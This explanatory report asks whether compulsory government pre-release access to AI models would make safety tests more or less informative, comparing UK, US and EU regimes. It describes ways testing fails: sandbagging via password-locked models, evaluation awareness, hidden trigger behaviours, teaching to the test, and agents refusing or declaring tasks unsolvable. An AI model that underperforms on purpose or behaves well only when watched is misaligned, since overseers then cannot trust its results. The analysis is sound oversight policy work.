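# Does compulsory pre-deployment access make government testing of AI models more or less informative?

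## How governments test AI models before release, and what makes a result informative

Pre-deployment testing takes place before a developer offers an AI model to customers or the public. Developers do most of it, but since 2023 a few governments have also tested models through public bodies. These bodies look for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The two best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

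Both work mainly through voluntary access, which a developer grants by agreement and may limit or withdraw. The alternative is compulsory access, which a developer must give by law, with a penalty for refusal. A government that can demand access would presumably see at least as many models as one that has to ask. But it might learn less from each model, because a developer under a legal duty may volunteer less and prepare more carefully. Almost no state has yet run routine compulsory pre-release tests of dangerous capabilities, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from the voluntary tests, economic theory, compulsory tests in other industries and experiments on models.

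### One test from start to finish

AISI is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, by its own count. CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

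Much of the work comes before the model arrives. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the institute's staff design, review and approve experiments in advance, and even draft the report, because a release date is often close and leaves little time for checking later. They choose tasks by working out how an ability could lead to harm. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, they write prompts as such an attacker would. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so they use proxies and ask experts whether the proxies are fair. A common proxy in cybersecurity is the "capture the flag" task, in which the model must find text that the testers have hidden in a target computer system.

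The developer then gives the testers access, usually by letting them query the model on the developer's own servers. The model may be a checkpoint, a copy saved during training, or a late snapshot of the product. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes tests of a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. An early copy gives the testers more time, but the developer may keep changing the model, and nobody has settled how similar two versions must be for a result on one to hold for the other.

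Testers also ask for a version of the model without safeguards. A finished model refuses many harmful requests, and separate filters block others, so a tester with access only to the finished product cannot easily tell whether the model lacks an ability or the safeguards are hiding it. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected, which let government testers develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. Testing with and without safeguards shows how much harm would be possible if the safeguards failed and how hard they are to defeat.

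Testing itself starts with automated question sets and tasks, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If these show a worrying jump in ability, specialists at the institute probe the model by hand. The most serious cases require several weeks and sometimes a study of whether people using the model outperform people using an ordinary internet search. UK AISI called this arrangement an ideal end state and left open how often the less intensive early tests miss something that more intensive later ones would find.

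At every stage, testers have to work at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) lists techniques such as prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, and generating many answers and keeping the best. The gains can equal those from training a model with five to twenty times as much computing power. Results also depend on how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, the testers allow. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure that reflected the token limit rather than the model's ability. Elicitation can also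 overstate ability if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks that they score, so the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

A score also doesn't show why a model failed, so testers read the transcripts. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (2025) examined 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, another set off the provider's policy filter in 30%, and several quickly declared hard tasks unsolvable. These failures are not good evidence that the models could not have done the tasks.

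The findings go to both governments and developers. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the testing is meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers strengthen their systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such exchange with a developer, in which the British testers attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI repaired them and the testers attacked again, in roughly weekly meetings. Officials from other government agencies can take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through a national security taskforce, and CAISI's agreements allow for classified testing.

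### How much the testers can see

The word "access" has covered very different arrangements between developers and testers. In the British case study just mentioned, Souly and colleagues could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to make such differences clear, with each level including everything in the one before it.

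| Access level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query it, including checkpoints and safeguards-off versions; read its reasoning; switch filters on and off | Its standing instructions, broad topics in the training data, summary statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Train it further on their own data; see the probability it gives to each possible next word; see how the filters respond | Detailed methods behind the internal tests, more of the settings used in the product | At least 20 business days |
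| AL3 (white-box) | Read and alter its internal states; train it towards any objective; examine the filters directly | Full internal reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

With AL1, a tester can rule out little beyond the dangers that competent questioning would reveal. Charnock and colleagues expect testers at this level to find only obvious vulnerabilities, because nobody can query more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. AL2 adds further training, which can revive an ability that the developer's safety training has only hidden. If testers find nothing dangerous at this level, that is evidence against dangers that a determined user could unlock with modest effort. At AL3, testers can look inside the model for signs of behaviour that no query triggered, such as a hidden response to a secret phrase. This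 gives the best grounds for ruling out concealment, but when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside tester had tried it on a closed commercial model.

The access developers give in practice does not always fit a single level. Anthropic let government testers see its filters' scores directly, which belongs to AL2. Yet Charnock and colleagues also record that outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, far short of the 20 business days that even AL1 requires, a figure taken from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The US executive order of June 2026 invites developers to provide up to 30 days of access, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the American maximum is only slightly longer than the European minimum. More access of one kind also does not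 make up for too little of another. A tester with every document about the training data would still struggle to find a hidden trigger by queries alone.

### When a result should change someone's mind

A test result is informative if it should change a well-informed reader's estimate of how dangerous a model is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. The reader multiplies the prior odds of danger by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more informative the result.

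Suppose that 30 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, the test flags 27 dangerous ones and 7 safe ones. It passes the other 66, of which 3 are dangerous. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 30% to about 4.5%, and a flag raises it to about 79%.

Now suppose that someone games the test, so that it detects only 50% of dangerous models while still flagging 10% of safe ones. It then misses 15 dangerous models instead of 3. Those 15 are among 78 passes, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only to about 19%. If detection fell to 10%, the test would flag dangerous and safe models equally often, and a pass would carry no information. The harm is worse when readers don't know about the gaming. A reader who still trusts the 90% detection rate will put the chance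 of danger at 4.5%, when it is more than four times as high.

These figures are illustrative, and no institute has published comparable figures for its own tests. The institutes also do not issue passes. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young to certify a system as safe. But test reports still make ministers and company boards more or less worried, and the same arithmetic determines how much their worry should change.

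It also shows why a high hit rate is a poor guide to a test's value. Kaur points out that a procedure which draws harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones does nothing to distinguish them. Rare harms pose a different problem. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of 520 prompts, the likelihood ratio between true harm rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 is 0.77, which would lower a 30% chance of the higher rate only to about 25%. A single run of a procedure that separates dangerous from safe models as sharply as the test in the example provides as much evidence as about 4,400 such prompts. Better elicitation therefore adds far more information than longer lists of questions.

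Several things can make a test less likely to detect a problem. Teaching to the test means changing a model so that it does well on a known test without changing what the test is meant to measure, for instance by training it to refuse the questions testers ask. Testers' queries usually run on the developer's machines, so UK AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log them. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, whether the developer arranges it or the model does it on its own. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built models that underperformed unless a password appeared in the prompt, as a stand-in for both cases. They note that a bad actor could train a model this way on purpose. A careless developer can produce the same effect by accident, by trying to remove a dangerous ability but only hiding it.

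Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. It matters most for tests of conduct. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that capability tests measure what a model can do, while alignment tests check whether it will misbehave, so a model that behaves well only when observed would pass an alignment test. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unconvincing setting. If the task would look like a test even in real use, the model would be just as suspicious there, and the result may still carry over. But a fake-looking tool or an implausible user gives the model a cue it would not have in real use. Pre-release checks can miss bad conduct. Anthropic has acknowledged that its own auditing gave no warning of the severe misalignment it later found when investigating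 security incidents.

### More models or better tests

The arithmetic so far covers a single model under test, but a government also cares about the models it never tests. Suppose a voluntary scheme covers 60% of models and detects 90% of the dangerous ones among them. If dangerous models are equally common inside and outside the scheme, it catches 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of all dangerous models. A compulsory scheme that covers every model must therefore detect more than 54% to do better, which it could still do if gaming lowered its detection rate well below 90%.

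That comparison depends heavily on the even spread, because the bar for compulsion is set by the share of dangerous models that the voluntary scheme covers. If developers hold back the models they have most reason to worry about, and the scheme covers only 30% of the dangerous ones, the bar drops to 27%. But UK AISI has aimed its tests at the models likely to match or pass the state of the art. If danger is concentrated in those models, and their makers have already agreed to testing, a voluntary scheme might cover 90% of the dangerous models but only a minority of all models. The bar would then rise to 81%.

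A scheme can also catch more dangerous models even though each result is less informative. Suppose the compulsory scheme detects 60% of dangerous models. Of the 30 dangerous models in every 100, it misses 12. The voluntary scheme misses nearly 14, because it fails to detect about two of those it tests and never sees another 12. Yet a model that passes the compulsory scheme has a 16% chance of being dangerous, compared with 4.5% under the voluntary scheme. On these numbers, a government that mainly wants to stop dangerous releases would prefer the compulsory scheme, but a hospital or bank deciding whether to rely on a model that has passed would prefer the voluntary result.

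Compulsion could change the outcome by affecting which models the institute sees, what developers reveal, how they prepare the model and how the model behaves. It affects coverage most directly, but if the same staff went from testing 60 models to testing 100, they would have 40% less time for each, and detection could fall even if no developer tried to manipulate the results. What developers reveal depends partly on their willingness to volunteer unfavourable or unrequested information. A law can require a version without safeguards and copies of internal reports, but it is much harder to require an engineer to mention in a weekly meeting that the model does better with a different set of tools. Preparation covers everything a company does to a model because a test is coming, from repairing real faults to training it to do well on that particular test, and a penalty for failure strengthens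 the motive for both. Compulsion affects the model's own behaviour least directly, since a model that can recognise a test can do so whether access is voluntary or compulsory. It would still matter if it made tests more uniform and so easier to recognise, or if it gave testers the deeper access they need to notice when a model has recognised one.

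## Where access is voluntary and where it is compulsory

Whether access is voluntary depends on what a government can do to a developer that refuses to give it. In December 2026 a developer could turn away British testers without legal penalty. It could also turn away American testers, although the US government had other powers that could hurt an uncooperative company. The European Union could fine a developer for refusing, but only after officials had asked for access to a particular model. None of the three required government testing of every advanced model before release. China does make companies test chatbots before registering them, but mainly for forbidden content rather than dangerous capabilities.

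### The United Kingdom

No law lets AISI demand access to a model or lets ministers stop a release. In June 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would make pre-deployment testing mandatory. The minister Feryal Clark replied in July that the government would bring forward AI legislation to meet a manifesto commitment (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: Regulation*, 2025). But in October, when asked to assess the effects of mandatory testing, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed instead to AISI's voluntary work with developers, which had covered more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: Testing*, 2025). By December 2026 Parliament had still passed no such law.

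Narayan gave the fullest defence of the voluntary system to MPs on 8 July 2026 (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He said that, to his knowledge, no country, "certainly outside the United States", had pre-deployment access because a statute required it. Yet the UK was the only country outside the United States that could test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He concluded that AISI had won its access through technical skill, and that ministers should judge any new mechanism by whether it would do as well. He did not rule out a statute later.

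Narayan's evidence supports only part of his conclusion. It shows that a government can get access without a law, but not that a law would make the government lose that access, since by his own account no comparable country had tried one.

Charlie Maynard, the MP questioning him, also doubted that the existing access was good enough. He said AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had produced only interim results on two Anthropic models because its testing window was so short. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models, but he called Britain's ability to get access "very tenuous". He also accepted that the UK could not stop a release. He added that it could not stop capable Chinese models that anyone can download either, so it had to strengthen its defences as well as test models.

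In August Narayan told Paul Sandle of Reuters that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. MPs pressed for more in November, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law. It counted the lack of a power to demand models and the lack of a power to halt their deployment as separate gaps. A country could have either power without the other. Officials who could only demand models could discover a danger and still depend on the developer to act, while officials who could only halt deployment might have to decide without having tested the model. The committee objects that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when AISI and the company disagree about safety.

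The argument reached the cabinet in early December. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) paraphrases Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, as telling a conference in Doha on 5 December that developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" should open their models to independent testers before release. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), she wanted such tests to become an established requirement, as safety assessments are in aviation and drug development, and she included models whose weights anyone can download. She did not clearly call for a statute. Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) quotes her as saying that the threats require "us not to wait to be compelled", which reads more like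 a call for developers to accept testing as a professional norm, whether or not the law requires it.

The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty. He told the BBC that Britain would face difficulty if it took a legal step and then "lost access to the frontier models". He said no country could pass such a law on its own. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) also reports that officials feared a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American systems. The government would rather seek common standards through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

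Reynolds and the officials were worried about different losses. A developer could stop selling its best models in Britain, which would hurt British businesses and public services, or keep selling them but stop giving AISI early copies, which would hurt the tests. A carefully drafted law could prevent the second loss by making early access a condition of sale, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. But this condition makes the first loss more likely, since a developer that dislikes it can leave the market. That risk depends on how much the British market is worth to the developer and whether larger markets impose similar terms.

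### The United States

CAISI's agreements, which covered five developers by May 2026, are also voluntary. The earliest, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave CAISI's parent agency, NIST, access to major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump added a second route by signing an executive order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) requires officials to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they may give officials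 access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for working out the details, and agencies finalised the framework that month.

The order does not force developers to take part. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that it expressly does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". If a developer does not take part, officials may have to wait until the model is on sale before they can test it. The scheme's threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that was dangerous only for its knowledge of biology would not cross it, so testers would need to get access to that model through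 CAISI's own agreements.

An earlier, much tougher draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review before release and formal government authority to evaluate models, The Next Web reported. Trump cancelled the planned signing on 21 May, saying the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

Lawyers disagree about whether a president could impose such a review without Congress. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) examines three laws that might supply the power and concludes that probably none does. It quickly dismisses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would be unlikely to accept the stretched readings required. It spends longer on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president support production with loans and grants, and make companies accept and prioritise defence contracts. The act also lets the government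 collect information from industry, for example by taking testimony or inspecting records and property. Ball and Frazier argue that this last power exists to find weak points in the country's industrial base, and is a poor fit for making companies hand over a working model for testing.

President Biden, however, used the same act in 2023 to impose testing requirements on AI developers, in an order that Trump rescinded in 2025. The rejected draft also suggests that some officials in Trump's administration thought a mandatory review was possible. But a president's use of a power does not show that courts would uphold it. The act's information-gathering clause is also easier to apply to a company's test results than to the model itself, so a government might have a stronger legal basis for demanding a developer's reports than for demanding to run its own tests. Congress could remove the doubt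 by passing a law.

Developers have reasons to cooperate even without a legal requirement. Ball and Frazier were unsure whether developers would agree to a short testing period, but they gave two reasons to do so. Agreeing would help a developer avoid blame if its model later caused serious harm, and a voluntary scheme was the most likely way to prevent a mandatory one. A company that agrees for the second reason is responding to the threat of compulsion.

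The US government can also act against a model through export-control law, which restricts the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. In June 2026 it issued a directive under that law that led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026) records a member of the House of Lords saying that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act. In the same debate, a minister said that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release, so the directive was not simply a penalty for refusing a test. But it showed American developers how quickly the government could take a product away, and they have reason to consider that when deciding whether to accept an invitation from officials.

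Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the June order "voluntary in form" and stresses how much machinery it creates, including the classified benchmarks and a review window run by the government. Given the directive, that description seems fair. American developers now cooperate knowing that the government can hurt them in other ways, which complicates any comparison between voluntary and compulsory testing. What they reveal to CAISI is a doubtful guide to what companies reveal when they feel free to refuse. For the same reason, a statute might change their behaviour less than its wording suggests.

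The directive weakens Reynolds's argument too. In July 2026 a second committee of MPs cited the American restrictions on Anthropic's models, and later limits on OpenAI's, as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Britain had passed no AI law that could have provoked those restrictions. Avoiding legislation removes one reason for a developer to withhold a model, but it doesn't protect Britain from decisions by the American government.

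AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The disclosure duties give officials more documents, and the audits will bring outsiders into the companies, but neither gives a government institute a model to test before release.

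### The European Union

The EU has gone furthest towards compulsion. Its AI Act applies to "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks, and places extra duties on developers of those with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Article 92* of the Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate them itself. It may do so to check whether a developer is obeying the Act when the documents it has requested are insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists, which suggests that it need not wait for one.

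The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for an evaluation. The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, and it may talk to the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can then request access, up to the level the developer's own employees have, and the developer must provide it. The request must state the legal basis, the purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to comply. Commission staff can run the tests themselves or appoint outside experts to do so.

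A developer that refuses access risks a fine under Article 101 of the Act of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission normally has five years to impose the fine, and a request for access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. It must first give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. If a developer refused access a few weeks before a launch, the Commission might not fine it until long after the model's release, and the fine would not give the testers the missing result.

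In an emergency, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens a formal case, and these may include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must show an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding (an initial view based on the evidence so far) that the developer has broken the Act. A worrying test result could help to establish the risk but would not by itself establish a breach, because a developer might have a dangerous model and still have followed every rule. Refusing access would arguably be a breach, because Article 92 makes access an obligation, but the Commission would still have to show urgency. After an evaluation, the Commission can use a separate provision, Article 93, to ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw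 or recall the model.

These powers let the AI Office inspect particular models, but do not require it to test every model. A developer can release one model after another without hearing from the Office, and Article 92 does not require evaluations to happen before release. So the EU has not created the compulsory scheme in the earlier example, in which testers saw all 100 models. Coverage under the EU's rules depends on how well officials choose which models to evaluate. If the scientific panel spots danger early, a few evaluations could cover most of the models that matter. But outside scientists usually learn most about a model once it is released and they can use it, which is too late for a pre-deployment test.

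The Commission also gained its power to fine these developers only on 2 August 2026, and the implementing regulation took effect on 10 August, so there are at most four months of practice to learn from. Over time the EU should provide the best available test of Reynolds's fear that a legal duty drives developers away. But the result may not carry over to Britain, because leaving a market the size of the EU would cost a developer far more than leaving the British one.

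### A proposal for a broader duty

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed an American law that would go further than the EU's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing at the leading developers, with evaluators working inside their labs. These duties would apply to leading developers automatically, whereas the EU's AI Office has to decide that a particular model needs an evaluation. The government could also block risky training, which would let officials intervene before a model is finished. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

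Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The charge has some basis. Anthropic already gives government testers access to its models, so a legal duty would burden it less than it would burden a competitor that does not. That is a reason to check the plan's details for advantages to Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether tests under such a law would be more informative.

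| Regime in December 2026 | What triggers access | Timing | Penalty for refusing | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Agreement between AISI and the developer | As agreed, before or after release | None | None |
| United States (federal) | An agreement with CAISI, or the developer's choice to join the June 2026 scheme | As agreed with CAISI; up to 30 days before release to trusted partners under the scheme | None in the scheme | None in the scheme, but an export-control directive led Anthropic to disable two models |
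| European Union | Insufficient information about compliance, or an investigation of systemic risk | No fixed point; the Commission sets a deadline in each request | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act |

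## Three views on what compulsion would do to the tests

Politicians and lawyers who debate compulsory access mostly argue about whether a government could impose it and whether developers would leave the market if it did. Few say whether officials would learn more or less about a model from a test that the law forced the developer to allow. But some of their arguments imply that compulsion would make results more informative, some that it would make them less so, and some that the legal basis matters less than the quality of the test. None of these published arguments makes the full claim, so readers have to supply the remaining steps.

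### More informative, because developers could no longer choose their own test

*Safety first?* (2024) makes the fullest argument for legal powers. It is a critique of AISI's first six months by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies data and AI. Press reports at the time said that three of the four largest developers had not given AISI the early access it asked for. Developers that did cooperate usually let testers send prompts to the model but not examine its training data. Testers might also see one version of a model while the company sold another with different safety features, a risk the group calls "bait-and-switch". Many evaluators told the group's researchers that current practice served companies better than the public. Companies had commercial reasons to test for performance and embarrassing failures, but fewer reasons to test for wider harm to society.

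The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a law that would make companies hand over models, training data and documentation, and would let AISI and other regulators block a release. It compared AI with medicines. Drug companies help decide what a clinical trial should measure, but the regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale, and the institute argued that this final say gives regulators the leverage to set standards. On this reasoning, compulsion would improve the tests over time, because a regulator that can withhold approval can reject a weak test and demand a better one, whereas a voluntary institute has to work with whatever test a developer will accept.

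The same premises also suggest that voluntary testing suffers from self-selection, because a developer that is free to decline has most reason to do so when it expects a bad result. In the earlier example, a voluntary scheme tested 60 of 100 models but only 9 of the 30 dangerous ones. An official who treated the tested models as typical would think that 15% of all models were dangerous, when the true figure was 30%. More than half of the 40 untested models would be dangerous. A shrewd official might treat a refusal itself as a bad sign, as economic theories of disclosure suggest, but only after learning that the model existed.

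Compulsion would also remove the threat of withdrawn access, which can affect what testers are willing to report. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes this point about private evaluators through a fictional one, Andy, who writes a favourable report because he fears that a company will otherwise never hire him or invite him back. A government institute does not depend on developers' fees, but it cannot do its job without models, and British ministers cite its access as proof that the voluntary system works. Under that system, its staff would therefore also have a reason to keep developers content.

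Timid reporting does the same damage as a gamed test. Suppose testers find 27 of 30 dangerous models, as in the original example, but tone down their reports on 9 of them for fear of losing access. Readers then see reassuring reports on 75 models, of which 12 are dangerous. The chance that a model with a reassuring report is dangerous rises from 4.5% to 16%, even though the testers found nearly all the dangerous models. If the law required access, a developer could no longer punish a harsh report by withholding its next model. Testers would still face some pressure, because they would want engineers' goodwill and a government keen on AI investment could press its own institute to soften its reports.

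Finally, a law could fix the timing, depth and publication of tests, which now depend on what each developer agrees to. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that outside testers, including CAISI, lack the time and access to test models rigorously, and recommends standardising access. Common terms would also make results easier to compare. If one developer gives testers a week and another gives them a month, a difference in scores may reflect the extra time.

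Many supporters of compulsion care at least as much about what happens after the test. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises a July report in which the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when harms appeared. The institute credits AISI with world-class technical skill but objects that it has no connection to enforcement, so officials can identify a risk without preventing it. The MP Anneliese Dodds made a similar complaint in May, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). She asked whether ministers should review the voluntary approach, because AISI's pre-release work had not stopped Elon Musk's chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. A right of access would have helped only if testers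 had looked for that fault and someone had the power to act on their findings.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee does not expect access to solve every problem either. It lists the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and the absence of safety evidence before release as separate gaps.

Two of the Ada Lovelace Institute's points also count against its remedy. In 2024 it warned that developers could easily game evaluations, for instance by training a model on the test questions. It said the voluntary system made such problems worse, but a company has more reason to cheat if it must pass a test before it can sell. The Institute also said that tests of a model reveal little about the safety of a product built on it, because that depends so much on who uses the product and where. Compelling access to the model would not fix this. The case for compulsion is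 therefore stronger on which models get tested, and on what terms, than on whether developers would take the test honestly.

### Less informative, because testers would lose developers' help

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) comes closest to stating this view in print. The think tank wrote it with people from industry, universities and civil society while the government was drafting an AI bill. They wanted Parliament to establish AISI in law as an independent technical body, but not to make it a regulator. They argued that AISI had earned respect through expertise, much like NIST in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. They thought regulatory powers would undermine that trusted position and AISI's productive relationship with industry.

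This is an objection to having one body both test and enforce, and it is compatible with compulsion. In the same paper, the Tony Blair Institute says that making companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding would be a step in the right direction. It would leave the details of model access to expert authorities rather than write them into an act of Parliament. The Institute therefore supports only the part of the case against compulsory access that concerns who should hold the powers.

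Ball and Frazier, who argued that the US president probably cannot impose testing without Congress, are mainly concerned with legal authority rather than informativeness. They propose a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks because the government could arrange it under existing law. They come closest to the question of informativeness when they discuss leaks. They say the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks, would have to guard what developers shared as carefully as it guards private researchers' reports of software flaws, or developers might decide that cooperation "invites leakage rather than partnership".

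Their plan also attaches a mild consequence to a bad result. If CAISI found that a model threatened important systems, CISA could use a federal fund to help exposed organisations assess and repair their weak points, and the developer would face no penalty or ban. This could give testers better information, although Ball and Frazier do not present it as a way to do so. A company has less reason to hide problems from testers if their findings bring help to possible victims than if they could keep its product off the market.

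British ministers defend the voluntary system by arguing that a law could make the country lose access to models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. But the ministers' argument concerns how many models AISI would see. If half the developers stopped cooperating, AISI could still learn as much as before from each remaining model. Showing that compulsion would make each test less informative requires a further argument about how developers behave after handing over a model.

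That argument starts from how much work the developer does in a test. Its engineers prepare the safeguards-off version, explain which tools suit the model and repair the connection when it fails halfway through a short testing period. A law could require all of this, but it could not easily ensure that engineers offer unprompted advice, which a good result can also depend on.

Suppose a developer has told a regulator in writing that its model cannot carry out a certain kind of network attack. During the government's test, one of the developer's engineers notices that the testers are using clumsy tools and knows that the model does much better with a different set. If the testers are only technical partners, the engineer can mention this and the result will improve. If they work alongside an enforcement team, the remark could become evidence that the company's written statement was false.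 The company's lawyers would probably tell the engineer to answer questions and volunteer nothing. The test would then underestimate the model, even though nobody had lied and every document had arrived on time.

A legal minimum can also become the usual amount. If the law requires 20 working days and one safeguards-off version, a developer that would have offered 30 days and several versions may stop at the minimum, because officials could expect any extra access again next time. Compulsion would then improve access to models from the least cooperative companies and worsen access to models from the most cooperative, which may be the models that matter most.

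All this depends on developers being candid now. But a company that cooperates to avoid a mandatory scheme, one of the motives Ball and Frazier describe, does not want testers to find something alarming enough to lead legislators to pass a new law. It might be prompt, polite and generous with its time while steering testers away from the worst results.

Separating the tester from the regulator may not solve the problem either. The Tony Blair Institute's paper cites the National Data Guardian as a possible model, since it issues guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner holds the enforcement powers. But the Institute also wanted AISI to share information with regulators, partly to help them hold developers to their safety commitments. A company's lawyers would see little difference between telling a regulator and telling a body that passes the information on. An engineer deciding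 whether to speak would care more about what the tester could pass on, and how others could use it, than about which organisation the tester belonged to.

### Less important than the test itself

In September 2026 leading AI companies committed to hosting "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. With companies offering deeper access voluntarily, attention turned to what evaluators would learn from it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence and addresses how to make sure the results are useful.

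The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, ties credible evaluation to independence, transparency and protection from company interference. One can infer from the letter that these conditions matter more than the legal basis for access, since an invited evaluator who had all of them could learn more than one who had a court order but none of them. However, the letter concerns evaluators whom companies invite in, rather than government testers, and its signatories want such conditions "standardized, codified, and enforced", which a statute could do.

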